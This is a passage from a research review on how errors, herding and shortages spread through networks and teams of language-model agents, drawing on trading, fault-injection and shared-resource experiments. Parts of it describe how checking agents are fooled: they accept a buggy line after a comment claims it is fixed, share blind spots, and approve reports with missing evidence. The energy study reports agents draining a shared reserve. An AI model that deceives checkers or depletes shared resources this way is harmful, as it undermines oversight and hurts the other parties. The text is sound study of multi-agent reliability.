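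The researchers used three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two neighbours per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, which produced hubs. Most agents in that network had three to five neighbours, but the largest hub had 155.

### Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count

To predict cascades, Baumann and Starnini first measured how a single agent responds. They defined $f(m,k)$ as the probability that an agent shares at one exposure when $m$ of the $k$ accounts it follows have shared. They estimated it from 200 queries for each pair $(m,k)$, or about two million queries per post.

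Classic threshold models assume that an agent acts once a fixed fraction or a fixed number of others have acted. If the fraction were all that mattered, 2 sharers out of 10 would have the same effect as 20 out of 100. In fact, agents shared with a probability of at most 0.01 in the first case and between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. A fixed count does not fit either, as the point where sharing becomes more likely than not shows:

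| Accounts followed | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

The ranges cover the four posts. An agent that follows more accounts needs more sharers, but the number of sharers needed rises more slowly than the number of accounts it follows.

The content of a post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post about guns, the agent passed it on with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for each of the other three posts. Among agents with 20 contacts, the probability of sharing varied much less from post to post.

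Because an agent can get several chances, its probability of sharing by the end of a run is higher than $f$ at any single exposure. If $m$ of its contacts end up sharing, that probability is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

The product is the probability that the agent declines every time. If it shares with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, it declines both times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it ends up sharing with probability 0.6.

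This formula does not depend on the order in which the contacts shared. The model is therefore equivalent to one in which each agent draws a random threshold at the start and shares once that many contacts have shared, which is a version of Granovetter's threshold model. Updating agents together or one at a time gives the same distribution of final outcomes, unlike in the spatial prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on the program querying an agent once for each new count when several contacts share in the same round. If three contacts shared and the program queried the agent only once, simultaneous updating would give the agent one chance to share, while one-at-a-time updating would give it three.

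### From one agent to a cascade

With the measured responses, Baumann and Starnini could calculate how far a post would spread without querying the model again. The last three columns give the smallest share of seeds at which each post reaches half of the agents:

| Post | Probability of sharing if one of three contacts has | Average of two neighbours | Average of five neighbours | Network with hubs |
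|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | 0.02 | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Three of the posts spread most easily on the network with hubs and least easily on the sparsest one. The post about guns spread most easily on the sparsest network, because one sharing contact was usually enough to persuade an agent with only two or three contacts. By Watts's condition, each new sharer of that post led to about 0.79 more sharers, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. That is below 1, the level at which a single seed could start a global cascade, but close enough that seeding the post with 1.6% of the population could spread it to about 73%.

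The full simulations, in which a language model controlled every agent, closely followed the predictions. This is not very surprising, because the agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the researchers had already measured how the agents respond to exactly that information. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. This is odd, because such agents should depart from their measured responses only by chance.

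### What a wrapped grid cannot show

Several earlier studies measured one response and applied it to every agent. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, measured how agents respond in a group where everyone sees everyone else. Baumann and Starnini tested what goes wrong when agents have different numbers of contacts.

They first averaged the response over every degree (number of contacts) that occurs in a network, counting each degree equally. On the network with hubs, degrees of ten or more made up 94% of the average, although only 11% of agents had that many contacts. The average therefore resembled the response of a hub, which shares after a smaller fraction of its contacts have shared. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged agent became more likely than not to share when about 20% of its contacts had, while typical agents, with three to five contacts, needed 37% to 46%. Across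 the four posts, the average predicted that at most 1% of agents would be needed to start a global cascade, but it actually took 4% to 13%.

Giving more weight to common degrees improved the predictions on average but did not remove the error. No simple correction would work, because the direction of the error depends on the post. On the sparsest network, the average underestimated how easily one contact could persuade an agent to share the post about guns, so it failed to predict the global cascade that a small share of seeds could start.

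A response measured in a single large group did even worse. The researchers gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post spread through every network from the smallest number of seeds they tried if agents applied this response to the fraction of their contacts who had shared the post, but no post spread more than about 1% beyond its seeds if they applied it to the number who had.

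The averaging error is zero when all agents have the same degree, because the average then contains only one response. Baumann and Starnini started with a network where every agent had seven neighbours and moved links to make the degrees less equal. The error in the predicted cascade size, averaged over different numbers of seeds, rose from zero to between 17% and 30% of the population.

A wrapped grid is also a network where all agents have the same degree. If each agent has four neighbours, two neighbours are always half of them, so no experiment on the grid can show whether agents respond to the number or the proportion. A grid with hard edges would help a little, because its border cells have fewer neighbours, and comparing von Neumann and Moore neighbourhoods would help more. Until someone makes these comparisons, it is risky to apply De Nobili's estimate of each neighbour's influence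 to an agent with a hundred neighbours. The committed-minority experiments by Passaro and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents met one partner at a time and did not know how many links they had.

The exact figures may not apply to other agents, since they come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The prompt also gave agents a reason to follow their contacts, because a user who wants engagement should share what is already popular. The agents had no private evidence about the post. The experiment therefore shows that a choice can cascade through language-model agents, but not that they herd in the sense of abandoning their own information.

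Deployed agents may also remember past interactions and know who shared a post, but $f(m,k)$ includes neither, which could matter a great deal. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a political influence campaign by agents with memories and personalities. Telling the campaigners who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy.

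### A proof that some agents must herd

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, gave agents private evidence and proved that they would eventually ignore it. The agents act in turn and try to identify an unknown state of the world, such as whether a product is good. Each agent goes through the same steps:

1. It receives a private text, and a language model reduces the text to one of a limited number of readings, such as "favourable" or "unfavourable".
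2. A separate program combines the reading with the *public belief*, which is the probability of each state given what earlier agents did.
3. The agent takes the action with the lowest expected cost.
4. Later agents see the action, but not the text or the reading, and update the public belief.

The second step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{B_{y,x}\,\pi(x)}{\sum_{x'} B_{y,x'}\,\pi(x')}$$

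where $\pi(x)$ is the public belief in state $x$, and $B_{y,x}$ is the probability of getting reading $y$ when the state is $x$.

Suppose there are two states, readings are right 70% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. While the public belief in the first state is between 30% and 70%, an agent follows its own reading. If the belief rises above 70%, the first state is still more likely even after a contrary reading. An information cascade then begins, as in the 1992 model, and the public belief stops changing.

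By the theorem, the agents reach such a point after a finite number of turns. The proof uses a result about *martingales*, quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. The public belief is a martingale, and because it must stay between 0 and 1, it has to settle toward a fixed value. Roughly speaking, it can't settle while actions still reveal new readings, because each new reading would move it by a noticeable amount.

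Letting each agent also see the last few readings delays herding but does not prevent it. In the example, an agent that sees one earlier reading as well as its own will follow two matching readings as long as the public belief is between about 16% and 84%, a wider range than with its own reading alone. Jain and Krishnamurthy also worked out how a controller could decide when to stop delaying herding, given that sharing observations improves the group's estimate but reduces privacy.

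The proof assumes finitely many states, readings and actions, and that agents know how reliable the readings are. Most importantly, it assumes that every agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, which is why a separate program does the calculation. The theorem therefore extends the 1992 herding model to agents that read text, but it does not show that a language model will herd if it makes the decision itself.

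Jain and Krishnamurthy tested language models that made their own decisions. In one example, they showed that a model's 200 classifications of hate speech were consistent with maximizing some measure of benefit while limiting its effort. However, an agent working alone can pass this test even if it can't work out what other agents' choices imply.

### A trading experiment with less herding

Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, tested that ability directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals, replacing the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

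In each round, eight traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier trades and the current price. Before learning the signal, the trader says what it would do if the signal were good and what it would do if it were bad. A trader is herding if most earlier trades were buys and it would buy whichever signal it got.

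Whether herding is profitable depends on how the price responds to trades. In the first version of the experiment, each trade moves the price by exactly as much as it justifies. The price already includes the evidence from earlier trades, so a trader should always follow its own signal. In the second version, the price moves too slowly because the market maker who sets it suspects that most trades are uninformed. After several buys, the asset is still underpriced, so a trader should buy even with a bad signal.

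In slides presented in June 2026 under the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave a breakdown of the decisions:

| Decision | People, accurate price | Models, accurate price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade on either signal, with the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
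| Same trade on either signal, against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on either signal, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models ignored their signals much less often than people did, but most of the human decisions that ignored signals were not herding. People followed the crowd in only about 5% or 6% of decisions, so the models' advantage in avoiding herding is smaller than their tendency to follow signals might suggest.

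The models also failed to herd when they should have. When the price moved slowly, following the crowd would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never did it. In one case, the price was 62 after four buys and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy with a good signal and sell with a bad one. It based those values only on its own signal. With the earlier trades included, the values should have been 96 and 83, and the agent should have bought either way.

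The same mistake can explain why some agents traded against the crowd when the price was accurate. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 15.5, two agents chose to buy even with a bad signal. One explained that the asset was worth 30, which again ignored what the sales implied. These agents had overlooked the evidence in the crowd's trades rather than spotted an error in them.

Hansen and Lee ran a third version in which the price stayed at 50. This version is the closest to the 1992 model, in which a sensible agent copies others once one choice leads by two. Herding would have been the better choice in about a third of decisions, but the AI models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

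A change to the prompt easily overcomes this reluctance. When told that theory recommended herding, agents herded in 47% of all decisions in the slow-price version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The hint gave away the answer, so this shows that the agents would accept advice to herd, not that they had learned when to do it. A bank that tuned its trading agents for profit could well remove the independence that makes the baseline results look reassuring.

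The colour of the signals also affected decisions. The original experiment used white for good and blue for bad. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference, but when Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, agents followed their signals in only 51% of decisions in the slow-price version. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. Llama 3 sometimes bought on either signal, apparently because it still treated green as good. If earlier copies had also bought, this would count as herding in the experiment, although a bias shared by all the copies could produce the whole sequence.

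### Why the designs give different answers

Baumann and Starnini's agents had no evidence of their own to ignore. They had only the post and their contacts' choices to go on, whereas each trader had a signal of known accuracy. The traders' prompt also made it easy to calculate a value from the signal alone. Working out what a series of trades implied was much harder, and most models didn't attempt it.

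Jain and Krishnamurthy's agents can't make that mistake, because a program does the calculation for them. The cost of an action also doesn't depend on how many agents choose it. In a market, a popular asset becomes more expensive, and the accurate-price version shows that this can keep even perfect reasoners from herding.

These differences suggest that better reasoning could lead to more herding in some settings. A model that correctly interpreted earlier trades would copy them when the price was fixed, since copying is then the best choice for each trader. All four models in the trading experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may act less independently. Repeating the fixed-price version with current models would test this. A researcher could also give Baumann and Starnini's agents private evidence about whether a post is true, and reward them for accuracy instead of engagement.

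### Markets where agents act alike without copying

Traders can all make the same mistake even if they never copy each other. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first measured how similarly seven language models trade. They gave each model the same 64 situations and removed the part of its response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. What remained included reactions to recent trends and analysts' opinions.

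If the average correlation between these remainders is $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $N$ agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a minimum of 0.010 however many models are averaged. Averaging a large group of such models would reduce these errors only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

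More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while having the same developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could affect much of the result.

The team then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The models saw an estimate of the asset's true value, which jumped twice during the 100 rounds. As models replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only models in the market, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences came mostly from how strongly each model reacted to a gap between price and value.

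Misleading news reversed this benefit. In every round, all agents received eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error grew with the number of models in the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline. Every order by the models had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments only 42% of Sonnet's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's.

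The agents were reacting to shared surroundings, since the error would have occurred even if no agent had seen another's trades. The test was also severe, because the comments all agreed and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. Agents that followed this advice may have treated it as an instruction. The paper links greater capability to greater risk, but each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so the simulations don't test whether a mixture of highly capable models would be more dangerous than a mixture of weaker ones.

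Other experiments also give reason to doubt that markets of language models would be calmer than markets of people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers, prices settled less reliably at the level where supply meets demand than they do among people. It also reports that model families behaved very differently from one another. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) had agents reconsider their trading style every ten trading days, partly to test whether they would switch to a more popular one. Overall, the agents' behaviour only partly matched theories of human investors.

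*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model traders formed price bubbles on a simulated social network, suggesting that they can feed each other's enthusiasm when they can communicate. The paper also uses recorded decisions by language models in a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. None of the trading systems it rated had the controls that market rules require.

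## Experiments on how errors and shortages spread through groups of agents

The misleading news in Ross and colleagues' market made every trader err, although no trader had to pass the error to another. A failure can reach many agents in three ways. Agents can pass faulty messages along the links of a communication network. The other two ways don't need those links. Agents that never exchange a message can still drain a resource they all need, and copies of one model can fail together because they share a weakness, such as a habit of accepting a certain kind of wrong answer. Cutting a link may stop a faulty message, but it won't restore a drained resource or remove a shared weakness.

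Most experiments on messages use *fault injection*, in which researchers damage one part of a system and compare the result with an undamaged run. The teams of agents are usually much smaller than the networks in the naming game, but they do practical work such as writing code.

### One faulty agent in a team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent in each of six teams of two to five agents. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. Their tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

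The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. One program rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but added errors that were hard to notice. Another intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents didn't know that anything had been changed.

| Structure | Example | Average drop in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
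| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | Analyst, coder and tester | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents talk in both directions | Two agents refine an answer together | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: some links run one way and some both ways | Two debaters and a judge | 5.5 |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchical teams' advantage is less clear, because the paper's conclusion gives their drops as 12.1 for one kind of fault and 9.2 for the other.

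Huang and colleagues attribute these teams' resilience to the higher-level agent's access to several versions of the answer, so hierarchy itself may not have protected them. A manager who received only one report would not have this advantage. In the debating team, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge also had an answer from a sound one. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only coder.

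The choice of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical teams. Faulty agents lowered performance by 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation. One of the two linear teams and one of the two flat teams did only programming, while both hierarchical teams did all four tasks.

Faults did more damage when they affected the agent that gave the instructions. An agent whose role is to follow instructions has little reason to question them. A team modelled on a software company scored 26.8 in programming with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A two-agent team showed a similar gap.

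In three teams, the score rose rather than fell when the share of wrong lines in a message went from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent told its partner to fix an injected error, and the partner also fixed an older error in the same piece of code. Threshold models can't produce this rise in scores because they don't account for how obvious a mistake is.

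### When a checking agent stops an error

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. They told agents that they could challenge the work they received, or added an inspector that read and corrected every message. These are the programming scores of the team made up of an analyst, a coder and a tester:

| | No added check | Agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
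| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Giving the agents permission to raise challenges recovered most of the loss without adding another agent. The agents could evidently recognise many of the errors but had not treated objecting as their job.

The agents were also easy to mislead. In one example, an agent spotted a faulty line of code but accepted the same line once it had a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Such comments could fool all six teams. The comment contained a verdict but no evidence for it, and later agents in an information cascade also receive only verdicts.

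A checker can fail because of a damaged message even if every agent works properly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in more than 29,000 runs, using 100 tasks, three team structures and three model configurations. They dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

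This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams did best. The difference comes from which messages the faults hit. When a fault affected instructions or tool results, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. When evidence disappeared on its way to the checking or deciding agent, the success rate of flat teams was about 66.5 points higher than that of the others. When that evidence arrived corrupted, the gap was about 42 points.

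Flat teams gained most of this advantage when the evidence could reach the later agents by another path. The judge in Huang and colleagues' debating team also had a second source. The two studies support giving a checker more than one source of evidence, but they are weak evidence for or against hierarchy. Changing to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs in a matched comparison, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5%.

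Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of trouble, rising to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. A report that lacks one piece of evidence can still look complete, so the checker approves it. Zhou and colleagues also tested a mechanism that recovered missing evidence from elsewhere in the system. It worked only if at least one available source was unaffected by the fault.

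A coordinator can also receive all the evidence and judge it by the wrong standard. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared failure records across team structures and found that each structure had its own typical problems. In layered pipelines, facts got lost before reaching later stages. In teams with a central coordinator, the coordinator's standard for checking work gradually diverged from what the workers were doing.

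### How much do teams multiply errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Each team had the same limit on the total text it could generate as a single agent.

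The paper's most striking claim is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These numbers do not mean that the teams gave wrong answers 17 or 4 times as often. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents generated. The last column below compares failure rates, calculated from the average success rates:

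| Structure | Tasks completed | Reported amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Workers who all talk to each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus links between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues report that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, slightly more than these averages imply. The ratio could not have been near 17, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

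A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets another limit. Suppose that $n$ agents each do a separate part of a job, each makes an error with probability $p$, and one error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

so it can fail at most $n$ times as often as a single agent. If three workers each err 10% of the time, the team fails 27.1% of the time. If a coordinator catches 60% of the errors, each worker's chance of spoiling the result falls to 4%, and the team fails 11.5% of the time. The paper cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as amplification factors, but Kim and colleagues' main experiments had at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of this kind.

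Independent workers also can't start a cascade among themselves, because they exchange no messages. Kim and colleagues' version combined the workers' outputs into one answer without comparing them or taking a vote, and errors still accumulated.

Checking reduced some kinds of error. A single agent left out necessary information at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, and a central coordinator brought this down to 8.3%. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. However, adding links between the workers raised the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what, from 1.8% with a coordinator alone to 12.4%.

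The coordinated teams still did no better on average than a single agent, partly because their messages took up text that the agents could have used for the task. Results varied widely between tasks. A central coordinator raised the average score in financial analysis by 81%, because different agents could research different parts of the question. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, independent workers scored 70% lower than a single agent. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification measure did not significantly predict success by itself. The task seems to matter at least as much as the structure, so teams should be tested on the work they will do.

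### Infections, thresholds and fading errors

To learn how an error moves through a team, researchers have to follow it from agent to agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim and recorded which agents repeated it or relied on it. They described the spread with a formula in which $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$:

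$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on with probability $\beta$ and drops it with probability $\delta$.

| Structure | Chance of passing it on, $\beta$ | Chance of dropping it, $\delta$ | Final share of agents |
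|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one central agent) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Mesh (agents linked to each other) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In all three structures, agents rarely dropped the claim after adopting it. The formula fitted the average curves closely. It describes simple contagion, in which one source can be enough to persuade an agent. At the mesh value of $\beta$, one mistaken neighbour persuades an agent with probability 37% per round, and three do so with probability 75%, regardless of how many other neighbours have the right answer. In a threshold model where an agent adopts the claim only once half of its neighbours have, one mistaken neighbour out of ten would have no effect.

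The fitted values nevertheless suggest that sound neighbours matter. If each link had the same effect, $\beta$ should be about the same in every structure, but it was much lower in the mesh than in the chain. An agent in a mesh reads more messages, so one false claim may influence it less. Baumann and Starnini saw a similar dilution when agents decided whether to share posts. Other differences between the teams could also explain the gap, and an average curve cannot show which explanation is right. A direct test would vary how many mistaken and sound neighbours an agent has.

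Xie and colleagues also derived an early warning sign. A small error should grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links and is high when messages have many routes back to where they started. For five agents that all read each other, it is 4. With the mesh values, the left side is 1.48, far above 0.025. Like Watts's condition for random networks, this one compares how fast an error creates new errors with how fast it dies out.

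This test can fail for a chain of agents. If messages run only one way, $\rho(A)$ is 0 because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the test predicts no growth. But an error by the first agent can still reach the last, so a team that passes the test may be unsafe if its work moves in one direction.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured partial changes instead of counting agents as mistaken or not. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From these pairs, they estimated how strongly each agent responds:

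$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}} \approx M\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}$$

The vectors hold scores for several kinds of change, such as factual errors and invented claims, and $M$ describes the agent's response. The team then combined these responses along the links of the workflow. For example, if three agents in a row each pass on 80% of a change, 51% of it reaches the end. If two paths lead to the final agent, their effects add up.

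Yu and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models and six workflows, including chains, hierarchies, debates and a mesh. Their predictions of which set-ups would be most sensitive had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about how an error will affect the whole team by measuring agents separately.

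An error in this model can fade a little at each step, with no tipping point. The final answers could still have a tipping point, because the model predicts how much the output changes, not whether it becomes wrong. A slight change in a number can ruin a result that a slight change in wording might leave intact. Compared with no retrieval, giving retrieved documents to the agent that the method identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more text.

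The same links can also carry deliberately harmful instructions from one agent to another.

### A reserve that four agents share

Agents can harm each other without communicating. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared store of electricity. Each agent had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night. Even if every agent saved its whole surplus in a private battery, each would be 2.75 kWh short, and the group would be 11 kWh short.

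Leaving aside gradual wear on the store and losses when agents add power, the amount in the reserve follows

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + rS_t\left(1-\frac{S_t}{K}\right) + \text{contributions} - \text{withdrawals}$$

where $K$ is the capacity, 60 kWh at first, and $r$ sets how fast the reserve renews itself. The reserve grows fastest when it is half full and does not grow at all when it is empty, as with fish in a lake. (A real battery doesn't renew itself in this way.) If the agents asked for more than the reserve held, the program cut every request by the same proportion, and the agents had to get the rest from the public grid.

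Each run started with 30 kWh in the reserve, the level at which it grew fastest, and lasted 24 rounds. The agents could use less power at night, contribute their daytime surplus or request less from the reserve. Each agent was instructed to keep its own operation going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve it or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others did.

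In the scarcest of the main settings, the reserve could grow by at most 9.17 kWh per round, so the agents had to reduce their combined shortfall of 11 kWh by 1.83 kWh. That is about 0.46 kWh each, or less than 5% of an agent's nightly demand. The researchers confirmed by calculation that a common policy could keep the reserve at or above its most productive level.

If the agents took the full 11 kWh every round and contributed nothing, the simplified formula gives this path:

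```
round             0     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10
reserve (kWh)  30.0  28.2  26.3  24.3  22.2  19.7  16.8  13.2   8.5   1.9     0
```

The reserve loses less than 2 kWh in the first round but more than 6 kWh in the ninth, because a smaller reserve grows more slowly. An agent that waits for an obvious shortage before saving power therefore starts very late.

The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of one model in each run and ten runs per setting. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, as an average proportion over the run:

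| Fastest possible growth per round | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when its growth could cover the 11 kWh and overused it when growth could not. In the scarcest setting, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this first happened in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. Early withdrawals made the agents rely more on the public grid later, and at least 93% of the electricity they needed from it fell in the second half of the run.

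The researchers tried two variations on the scarcest setting. When they made the reserve renew faster but raised demand to match, all three models still drained it. When they let the models reason for longer, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly. They did not test remedies such as letting the agents talk, setting quotas or publishing each agent's use.

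Self-interest alone does not explain the result, because the researchers calculated that selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, selfish agents would drain it about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore acted like impatient planners, although the researchers caution that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews could produce the same behavior.

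The agents' lack of memory may be part of the explanation. Each agent received the reserve's current level and expected growth but no record of earlier rounds, so it could not see that the level was falling. Deployed agents often have such records, and adding them to the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

As in the overload models, the outcome of the experiment depends on whether demand exceeds capacity. But the threshold here applies to the reserve, not to individual agents, who don't wait for a certain number of others to draw power. The shortage reaches all four agents at once instead of spreading along links. Recovery also works differently than in a sandpile, where an avalanche makes room for new grains. The reserve grows from the power left in it, so once it is empty, it can recover only if the agents put power back.

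### Why ten copies are not ten safeguards

All four agents in each of those runs were copies of one model, so any habit of asking for too much appeared in all of them. A shared habit is even more of a problem among agents whose job is to check each other. Suppose that one checker misses a certain error 10% of the time:

```
ten independent checkers all miss it:     0.1 × 0.1 × ... × 0.1  =  1 in 10 billion
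ten checkers with the same blind spot:    0.1 × 1 × ... × 1      =  1 in 10
```

If all ten checkers miss the same errors, nine of them add nothing. Even a partly shared weakness removes most of the benefit. If half of each checker's misses come from a common blind spot, all ten miss the error about 5% of the time, which is half the miss rate of a single checker. A majority vote doesn't help either when most of the voters give the same wrong answer.

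Different models also share errors. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time on a question with four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. This fits the link that Ross and colleagues found in trading decisions.

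Building a team from different models may still help, but the evidence is mixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web-browsing tasks. Those with a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, while those without one scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The researchers measured success but not whether the agents made the same mistakes, so mixing models could still reduce shared errors while lowering the average quality of the work.

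A check that doesn't rely on a language model avoids the problem for the errors it can detect. One of Huang and colleagues' linear teams ran its code through an external compiler, and syntax errors had very little effect on that team. But a compiler accepts code that runs and does the wrong thing, and such errors did more damage than syntax errors on average across the six teams.

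## Observations of deployed agents compared with the grid

In all of these experiments, researchers decided which agents could reach each other. In deployment, that depends on how engineers design a team, what a website shows its users or which machines are close together. Work teams, a social network for agents and a message board that agents set up for themselves are all connected very differently from a grid. Vehicles and robots have neighbours, as grid cells do, but they also depend on services that their neighbours don't provide.

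### Teams with a lead agent

In a common design for work teams, a lead agent assigns tasks to *subagents*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a team. The lead plans how to answer a user's question and creates subagents, usually three to five at once, to search for different parts of the answer. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can consider at once) and reports back to the lead. The lead waits for the whole batch to finish before it continues, and it cannot redirect subagents while they work. Subagents cannot coordinate with each other.

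These links form a star. With five subagents, the lead has five neighbours and each subagent has one. A subagent's mistake can reach another subagent only if the lead accepts it and repeats it in a later task, but a mistake in the lead's plan can reach all five at once. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that faults did more damage in agents that gave instructions.

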